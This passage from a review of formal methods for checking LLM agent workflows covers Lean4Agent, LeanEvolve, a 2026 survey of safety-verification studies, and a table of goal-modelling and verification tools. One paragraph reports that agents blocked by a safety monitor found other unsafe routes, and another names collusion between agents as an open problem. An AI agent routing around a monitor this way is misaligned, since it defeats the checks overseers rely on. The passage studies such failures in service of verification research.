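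For each of two tasks, Wang and colleagues picked three workflows that passed the second layer and three that failed, and ran them with five language models. On 50 hard software problems, the passing workflows solved 58.3% and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%.

The direction of the effect is convincing, since the passing workflows did better with every model on both tasks. But six workflows per task is a small sample, and some of the conditions are design advice. A rule that answer options need independent judgement could improve results without any proof. The experiment doesn't compare Lean with an experienced reviewer or a plain checklist.

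A companion method, LeanEvolve, revises the workflow based on a failed run and retries the same problem. It solved another 7.5% of the software problems on average, but the revisions used error messages from the tests, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much simply retrying would have gained.

### Coverage and scale in the 2026 survey

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026. Fifteen deal mainly with verification, ten with enforcement and eight with specification (one study falls into two of these groups), and the rest provide background. Temporal logic is the most common formal basis, used in 13 studies. Only one study uses a probabilistic model, although language models are themselves probabilistic.

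The verified systems in the survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Real software tasks can take hundreds, and none of the studies demonstrates model checking on plans that long. Static checks on a fixed workflow graph scale much further, but many agents make up their plans as they go, so there is no complete graph to check in advance. The survey also lists interactions between agents, including collusion and the delegation of trust, as an open problem. SI* has had terms for delegated trust since 2005, but they describe the people and programs in a design, not what a language model will do.

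Blocking unsafe actions is not enough either. In one study of customer transactions, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes.

The survey rates the evidence for seven of its nine main claims as very low in certainty. Its count of studies is also incomplete. A repeat of its search in September 2026 returned only 13 of the original 38 studies, along with ten eligible ones that the first search had missed.

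### Whether formal notation repays its cost

Most of these extensions seem to have few users. The T-Tool and agentTool III seem dormant, and the best evidence of use outside universities is still the railway project. By contrast, popular platforms for language-model agents include type checks and some graph checks, which require no extra notation from developers.

Critics have long objected that goal models take too much time to build and become hard to read as they grow. Al-Neaimi and colleagues similarly complain that formal languages demand a lot of detail and produce formulas that end users struggle to approve. Horkoff and Yu argue in *Analyzing Goal Models* that the great variety of techniques is also a barrier to adoption, because practitioners don't know which to choose.

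Aydemir, Dalpiaz and colleagues reply in *The Next Release Problem Revisited* that the effort depends on the task. Their example is choosing features for a product's next version. Managing releases is a long-term investment, so a team can reuse the same model many times. The 2026 survey also mentions a study of 12 users in which model checking improved their plans and their satisfaction.

The argument from repeated use seems right as far as it goes, and it also explains the railway project, where a mistake is expensive and the standard lasts for decades.

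 A one-off design for a small system offers neither advantage, and there a goal graph or a static check is probably enough.

Language models could change this calculation by writing the formal version themselves. According to the survey, on a benchmark for translating descriptions into planning problems, GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the correct problem only 24.8% of the time. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current ones may do much better.

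In the more recent Lean4Agent paper, Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 conditions that a language model had written for 12 workflows and found 36 mistakes, an error rate of 2.5%. That rate is low for a single condition, but it amounts to an average of three mistakes per workflow. If the mistakes were spread at random, only about one workflow in twenty would have none.

Correcting the 36 mistakes didn't change whether any workflow passed. But 34 of the mistakes made a condition, usually a precondition, too permissive. This is dangerous because a step whose stated precondition is too permissive will pass the check even when earlier steps don't supply what it needs. No program can detect this by comparing the formula with the designer's intention, because the intention exists only in prose or in someone's head.

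Drafting therefore shifts the designer's work from writing to reviewing. This is worthwhile for short conditions on single steps, which a designer can read next to the instruction they came from. The benefit is less clear for a specification like the exam model, whose many constraints interact, unless the designer can also review example runs.

### Choosing an extension

| Question | Extension | Model it needs | Automation | Main limit |
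|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can these goals be met together, and what is the cheapest way? | Goal-graph reasoning (GR-Tool) | Goals with AND, OR and contribution links | Full, once the graph exists | No order of events; evidence for a goal never cancels evidence against it |
| Does everyone who uses a resource have permission, from someone who trusts them? | Secure Tropos with SI* | Actors, ownership, delegation and trust | Full, in Datalog | Permissions have no beginning or end |
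| Do the roles act in a safe order? | Gaia with FSP and LTSA | Role expressions and a model of the environment | Translation by hand, automatic search | Finite models; no settled translation rules |
| Do the diagrams follow the method's rules? | INGENIAS | Diagrams based on its metamodels | Automatic for single properties | The designer combines the results by hand |
| Does a protocol keep a condition true for any number of agents? | B method | Variables, an invariant and operations | Proof, often with expert help | An agent can wait forever without breaking the invariant |
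| Do agents that handle many cases keep them apart and avoid deadlock? | Coloured Petri nets | A net whose tokens carry data | Automatic if the data has few values | The language model may choose the wrong label |
| Does each step of a language-model workflow get what it needs? | Lean4Agent | A workflow graph with conditions on each step | A language model drafts the conditions and Lean checks them | Assumes that every step can succeed; drafted conditions may be too weak |
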